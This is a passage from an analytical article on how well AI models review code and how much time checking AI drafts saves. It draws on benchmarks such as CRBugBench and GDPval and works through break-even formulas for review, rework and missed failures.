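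The 64.2% matters more for reducing misses. People had already caught every bug in the first group, so an AI that finds the same ones might save effort but wouldn't prevent further misses. The second group had got past whatever human review the projects carried out. Reviewers could have stopped almost two-thirds of these bugs if they had received the agent's comments and acted on the correct ones.

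Neither figure is comparable with a human detection rate. By construction, people caught 100% of the first group and 0% of the second. Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, but this is simply because they put 500 tasks in each group. Their figure for humans and the best agent together, 82.1%, follows from the same choice:

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 64.2\% = 82.1\%$$

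A fair comparison would need new human reviewers to read the same pull requests without knowing about the bugs. Even then, the benchmark would leave out bugs that nobody has found, and those may be the hardest for both people and AI to find.

The agents performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 similar tasks from two very large private code collections at one company. The company's bugs more often required knowledge from outside the proposed change, but that difference explained only 20% of the gap. Memorization may explain some of the rest, because the models' training data could have included the public projects' later fixes but not the private code.

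### How many false alarms?

CRBugBench doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. The best agent reported about six or seven findings per review, but each task has only one known bug. The other findings could be real bugs that people missed, minor complaints or mistakes. Every task also contains a bug, so the results don't show how many objections the agents would raise to correct code.

When few pull requests contain bugs that human review would miss, even a good AI reviewer can require a lot of reading for each extra bug it catches. Suppose one pull request in ten contains such a bug, and a team reads the first five AI comments on every request. In 100 requests, the team reads 500 comments and catches about 6.4 of the ten bugs, or one for every 78 comments. At a minute per comment, each additional catch takes an hour and 18 minutes. That time is well spent if the bug would have charged customers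 twice, but perhaps not if it would have put a button in the wrong place. Some of the other comments may also be useful, which would offset part of the time.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of error with newer models in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*. They gave AI reviewers 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels indicated that 55 were wrong. Each reviewer accepted or rejected each change, and the researchers varied how much effort the model put in.

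| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

These reviewers raised few false alarms but missed many defects, the opposite of GPT-4.1's behaviour on chip designs in Mahmud's study. At high effort, Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected only two of the 35 correct changes but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones. If about 17% of incoming changes were wrong, as in the larger Django collection, about 9% of the changes it accepted would be wrong. The review would cost 12 cents and take less than a minute, but a team would still need another way to find the remaining wrong changes.

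The 45% may overstate the misses. The stricter tests sometimes required behaviour that the original request hadn't mentioned. An AI model judged that the request clearly required the tested behaviour for six of the 55 wrong changes and did not require it for 32, so approving some of those 32 may have been reasonable. Every wrong change had already passed one set of tests, so the easiest errors were gone before the review began.

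Shen and colleagues also found evidence that memory is a problem for such benchmarks. Given only the problem descriptions, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the lines changed in the official fixes, excluding lines that appeared in the descriptions. But remembering a fix didn't seem to help. Opus accepted wrong changes more often in reviews that relied on memory (71%) than in others (46%), perhaps because those changes were harder to judge. So it is unclear whether memory raised or lowered the scores on CRBugBench.

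### Letting AI approve the code

Meta has replaced human review for some code changes on a very large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. It first excludes changes to sensitive areas and estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause trouble. An AI model then checks most of the candidates for signs of risk. A change that passes every check can enter the main code without prior human approval. Any other change goes to a human reviewer.

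RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes, and about 332,000 of them entered the main code. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. This is good evidence that Meta can identify a large group of changes that need little human attention. But RADAR selects the safest changes, so the comparison is poor evidence that the AI reviews code better than people do.

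Selection alone could produce a large difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate, even without any review.

The saving in human time is hard to calculate. Some changes written by people still receive a human review after they enter the main code. Many of the other changes are routine clean-up that software generates in bulk, and Meta might not have made all of them if people had needed to review each one. Adams and colleagues report that the median elapsed review time was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes, and that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the second figure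 may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, benefits if companies look for a separate AI reviewer.

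The 47% doesn't rule out other people checking the code. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. But verifying the flags can only remove false alarms, and somebody has to read the unflagged code to find what the AI missed. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, so many may not notice if their AI reviewers miss more than people used to.

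### When two reviewers miss the same bugs

An agent that misunderstood a request while writing the code may misunderstand it again during the review. A second check is less useful when it tends to miss the same errors as the first, which is also true of two human reviewers.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the defects. If their misses are independent, both miss only 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they are identical and miss exactly the same defects, the pair still misses 30%, and the second review has achieved nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

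$$m^2 + \rho \, m(1-m)$$

where $m$ is the share that each reviewer misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if they are the same.

| Correlation | Defects both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
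| 1 | 30% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second review takes as much work as an independent one but catches half as many additional defects.

CRBugBench suggests that AI reviewers largely catch the same bugs. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of the bugs that people had found only after merging. Three reviewers with that detection rate would catch about 87% if their misses were independent. When Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three reviews by that model, it caught 53.6%, at more than three times the cost. Combining reviews by three different models did no better, at 52.8%. The combining agent may have dropped some correct findings or ranked them below fifth, which could explain part of the shortfall. But even among the first ten findings, the combined reviews caught no more than 58%.

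Models with different training can make the same mistake when they read the same misleading explanation. For one bug in the benchmark, a code comment and the pull request description both said what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it.

Other experiments found more benefit from a different model, at least in some pairings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

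Review by a different model can also make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had a reviewer correct each solution without running the code.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
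| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three and broke three others. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's solutions but broke 13. GPT-5.5 did improve its own solutions considerably, so self-review can help. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was a different model. These reviewers also rewrote the code directly, whereas a person who reads an AI's comments can reject the bad ones.

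Better models' errors may not be more independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. These results show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while the correlation in the formula above concerns how often both are wrong. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a second company's model provides an independent check.

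The overlap is probably worst when the error depends on something that isn't in the code. In experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five familiar kinds of bug every time but was much less reliable when the code broke an industry convention. One function used a straight line to estimate interest rates between known values, when the convention called for a logarithmic method. In all five reviews, the AI criticized the function for assuming the data was sorted but declared the code correct.

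Without information about the convention, five more AI reviews would probably have missed it too, but a person who worked with interest rates might have noticed it at once. The team could also have described the convention in the AI's instructions. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents had used or seen review instructions written for a particular project or team.

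## How good must an AI draft be before checking it beats doing the work?

A person who rejects an AI draft has spent time checking it and still has to do the work. AI therefore saves time overall only if the usable drafts save more time than people spend checking all the drafts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed to estimate how many drafts must be usable.

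GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work. Experts in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and mechanical engineers, turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the expert's finished version. In one example on the conference poster, a golf-club concierge must turn notes and screenshots into a printable guide to handling reservations. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one, without being told which was which.

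For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, the experts said the work took them 404 minutes on average. Software logs show that graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they saw a task. Dividing 109 by 404 gives a review ratio of 0.27.

### The break-even point

Suppose someone asks an AI model for a draft, reviews it, and uses it if it is good enough. If it isn't, they discard it and do the whole task themselves. Let $M$ be the time the model takes, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time a person needs to do the task, and $w$ the share of drafts that are good enough. The person always spends $M + R$, and spends a further $H$ on the share $1-w$ of tasks where the draft fails:

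$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-w)H$$

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its version 39% of the time. If a person spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft and redoes the other 61% of tasks at 404 minutes each, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives the 1.12 speedup that Patwardhan and colleagues report. GPT-4o was faster but much worse, so a person using it would have been slower than one working alone.

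| Model | Drafts good enough | Expected time | Speedup with one draft | Speedup if the person keeps asking for new drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Using AI saves time when the expected time is less than $H$, which happens when

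$$w > \frac{M+R}{H}$$

If a model takes five minutes per draft, producing and reviewing each draft takes 114 minutes, and each usable draft saves 404 minutes. The drafts therefore save time overall only if more than about 28% of them (114/404) are usable, or at least 29 in 100, which is why o4-mini barely helped.

The same threshold applies to asking for another draft after a bad one, because each new attempt takes another $M + R$ and has a chance $w$ of saving $H$. Someone who keeps trying until a draft is good enough spends $(M+R)/w$ on average. With GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, less than if they stopped after one attempt, but with GPT-4o it is almost 15 hours. This assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success. A model that has failed a task once may be likely to fail it again, although a person can improve the request after seeing what went wrong.

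The published speedups are calculated from averages, which can mislead because the models did best on tasks of up to two hours and worse on longer ones. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and half take 708, and a model succeeds on 60% of the short ones and 18% of the long ones. The average task length is still 404 minutes and the average success rate is still 39%. But more of the failures are now long tasks, so redoing them takes an average of 310 minutes per task instead of 246, and GPT-5's speedup of 1.12 falls to 0.95, which is a slowdown. A person who knew this would use AI only for the short tasks. If review takes 27% of the working time on those too, they would save almost half an hour on each.

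Treating every failed draft as worthless is an error in the other direction, because people can keep parts of many bad drafts. If repairing a draft takes half as long as starting again, GPT-5's speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.7. If repairs take less than about 72% as long as starting again, AI saves time even when no draft is usable as it stands. The 28% threshold is therefore right when people must either accept a draft or redo the work, but much too strict when they can repair the draft.

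### The limit that review time sets

If every draft is good enough, a person still spends 109 minutes reviewing each one, compared with 404 minutes doing the work themselves. Even with a model that finishes instantly, they can work at most 404/109, or 3.7, times as fast as before. This limit is the time it takes to do the work divided by the time it takes to review it. If reviewing some other kind of work takes 80% as long as doing it, the largest possible speedup is 1.25 times, however good the AI becomes.

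GPT-5 was too unreliable for the ceiling to matter much, but newer models are closer to it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives GDPval rates from April 2026, which seem to be the newest available. The announcement of the later GPT-6 Astra did not include a GDPval score, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula, not measured. They assume a model takes five minutes and review still takes 109 minutes.

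| Model | Graders preferred it or called it a tie | Calculated time | Calculated speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 246 minutes | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 232 minutes | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 194 minutes | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 183 minutes | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 175 minutes | 2.3 |

These rates count ties as successes, which seems reasonable, since a draft as good as an expert's is presumably usable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 clearly won 49.8% of its comparisons, and counting only those wins would lower its calculated speedup from 1.7 to 1.3. GPT-5's rate barely depends on how ties are counted, so comparing the old and new models is less of a problem than it might appear.

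The five minutes may also be too short. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as the experts, so it could take up to 37 minutes per task. If GPT-5.5 took that long, its speedup would be just under 2. But a person can do something else while the model runs, so this delay affects elapsed time much more than hands-on time.

With GPT-5.5, review takes 109 of the 175 minutes. Halving the review time would save another 55 minutes, almost as much as the 61 minutes saved if every draft were perfect.

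Models have improved since April, but their newer scores can't go into the formula because they don't show how often a draft matches an expert's. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adapted GDPval to compare models with each other, using Elo ratings like those in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer its work about 81% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the later GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps partly because it took far fewer steps per task. With full review, even a perfect successor could make a person only about 1.5 times as fast as they are with GPT-5.5.

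### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes, but we have so far assumed that they accept every good draft and reject every bad one. In the experiments on AI-written code, reviewers missed about half of the errors. Doctors checking draft replies to patients missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

Let $p$ be the share of drafts that really are good, $d$ the detection rate for bad ones, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, here the share of good drafts that the reviewer rejects. Let $L$ be the cost of a bad draft that gets through, expressed as working time. The expected cost of using AI is then

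$$M + R + \big[(1-p)d + pf\big]H + (1-p)(1-d)L$$

The part in square brackets is the share of drafts the reviewer rejects, rightly or wrongly, and somebody then has to do those tasks by hand. The last term is the cost of the failures the reviewer misses.

In a hypothetical set of 100 drafts, 80 are good. The reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
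|---|---|---|
| 80 good drafts | 72 | 8 |
| 20 bad drafts | 8 | 12 |

The reviewer rejects 20 of every 100 drafts, so the average time per task is 5 + 109 + 0.20 × 404, or about 195 minutes. That is less than half the 404 minutes needed to do the work by hand, but the reviewer also accepts eight bad drafts in every 100. If each of these missed failures loses $L$ minutes, the total time per task is 195 + 0.08$L$ minutes. Before counting those losses, using the AI saves 209 minutes per task, so the saving disappears if $L$ is about 2,600 minutes, or 44 hours.

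A clumsy slide takes far less than 44 hours to put right, but the harm from a wrong dose or a miscalculated bridge load can far outweigh 44 hours of work. Because $L$ is an average, a few disasters can dominate it. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, so roughly one in ten of these failures was catastrophic. If a bad draft takes four hours to put right and a catastrophic one takes 1,000, the average is about 107 hours, far above the break-even point of 44. This assumes that reviewers miss both kinds equally often, but they may well be better at noticing the catastrophic ones.

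The detection rate has an awkward effect on the clock, because a reviewer who finds less wrong has less to redo.

| Detection rate | Average time per task | Missed failures per 100 tasks | Cost per missed failure at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 171 minutes | 14 | 28 hours |
| 60% | 195 minutes | 8 | 44 hours |
| 90% | 219 minutes | 2 | 154 hours |

If a company measured only time, its worst reviewers would look the most productive. The table uses a review time of 109 minutes for every reviewer, which probably understates the time the most careful one needs, since finding 90% of the bad drafts would usually take longer than finding 30%.

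A 10% false-alarm rate also adds 32 minutes to the average task. Maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human-written code changes that their own projects had once accepted. If all of those rejections were mistakes, and reviewers of other work were equally strict, false alarms would add 103 minutes per task.

Asking for more drafts is also less attractive when the reviewer makes mistakes, because each extra draft is another chance for a bad one to pass. If a weak model got only one draft in eight right, the same reviewer would accept 35 bad drafts and about 11 good ones out of every 100. A person who kept asking until a draft passed would end up with a bad one about three-quarters of the time.

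### When to skip the check

Using every draft without review would take five minutes per task and let all the bad ones through, for an average total of 5 + 0.2$L$ minutes per task. In the example, review adds 190 minutes per task, including rework, and prevents 12 failures per 100 tasks. It saves time overall only if $L$, the time lost to each failure, is more than about 26 hours.

That leaves a narrow range in which checking is the best choice. It takes the least total time when a failure would lose the person between 26 and 44 hours. Below that range, using the drafts unchecked is faster, and above it, doing the work by hand is faster.

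Better drafts raise both ends of the range of failure losses for which checking is the best option. If 95% of drafts were good and the reviewer performed as before, that range would be about 89 to 200 hours lost per failure. So as AI improves, people will have good reason to stop reviewing ordinary work in full and to use AI for riskier work, as long as they check the riskier work.

These boundaries come from one kind of review, which takes almost two hours. A team could instead spend ten minutes on the riskiest part of each draft, or fully review one draft in five, and either might beat all three options. The team could also get the calculation badly wrong if it leaves out losses to other people. For example, a clinic that counts its own staff hours but not the harm to a patient will skip checks it ought to make.

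### When the person also makes mistakes

Comparing a fallible reviewer with a perfect worker is unfair to the AI. Experts make errors in their own work, including in some of the physics solutions that *TheoPhysEval* first treated as correct. Let $h$ be the share of tasks in which a person working alone makes a serious error that nobody catches. Doing the work by hand then costs $H + hL$, and so does redoing a rejected draft. Using AI is cheaper when

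$$M + R + \big[(1-p)d + pf\big](H+hL) + (1-p)(1-d)L < H + hL$$

In the example, eight of the 80 drafts the reviewer accepts (10%) are bad. If people's own work also fails 10% of the time, the AI adds no failures, and it saves time however many hours each failure wastes. If their work fails 5% of the time, the AI stops saving time once each failure wastes 87 hours, about twice the earlier figure.

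The same inequality gives the share of AI drafts that must be good before checking them beats doing the work. These figures still use a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Cost of a missed failure | Person never fails | Person fails 5% of the time | Person fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 40 hours | 79% | 71% | 64% |
| 100 hours | 90% | 81% | 73% |

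When failures do little harm, the person's error rate hardly affects the answer, which stays close to the original 28%, but it matters a great deal when failures do serious harm. An organisation deciding whether to rely on AI drafts for important work therefore needs to measure its employees' error rate as well as the AI's, and few seem to do so.

Human work is often reviewed too, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left this out. If a supervisor would also spend 109 minutes reviewing an employee's version, doing the task by hand takes 513 minutes including review. For a perfect reviewer, the threshold then falls from 28% to 22%, and the largest possible speedup rises to about 4.7.

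### How far to trust the inputs

The most doubtful number is $w$. In GDPval, a draft succeeds if a grader likes it at least as well as an expert's version, but someone at work only needs it to be good enough. When GPT-5's losing drafts were graded again, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings the new grader thought the AI's version was better. If only the 29% of losing drafts rated bad or catastrophic were unusable, about 18% of all GPT-5's drafts would have failed instead of 61%, and the speedup would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

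A draft can also be better than the human version it was compared with and still be unusable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which six models, including the two in the title, attempted some of the organisation's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's standard may be unusually high, but the result is a reason not to read 84.9% as the share of drafts an employer could use.

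Graders also disagreed with each other. On average they agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people who each picked GPT-5's version at random 39% of the time would agree in about 52% of cases, so 71% is better than chance but not by a wide margin. Averaging many grades makes $w$ fairly stable for a model, but a manager can't tell from it whether a particular client will accept a particular draft.

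The 109 minutes could be too high, because graders read at least two versions of each task, ranked them and wrote detailed justifications, while someone checking a draft at work reads one version and may write nothing. It could also be too low, because choosing the better of two reports doesn't require tracing every figure to its source, as an audit would. Unlike someone with only the AI draft, the graders also had an expert's version to compare it with, so if the totals differed, they knew where to look. An audit that took 200 minutes would raise the threshold to 51% and lower the ceiling to about 2.

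The 404-minute average comes from the experts' own estimates. Other experts checked those estimates, but professionals may misremember how long a job took, and software developers have badly misjudged how AI affected their own time. If the true average was 291 minutes, GPT-5 saved no time. Patwardhan and colleagues also give a higher average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the threshold to 20% and raise the ceiling to 5.2.

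Finally, the formula leaves out the time it takes to explain the task. Graders judged 89% of GDPval's requests to be well specified. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Somebody at work has to supply those details. If writing them down takes 30 minutes that the person wouldn't have spent if they did the job alone, the threshold rises from 28% to 36%, and even perfect drafts make the person only 2.8 times as fast.
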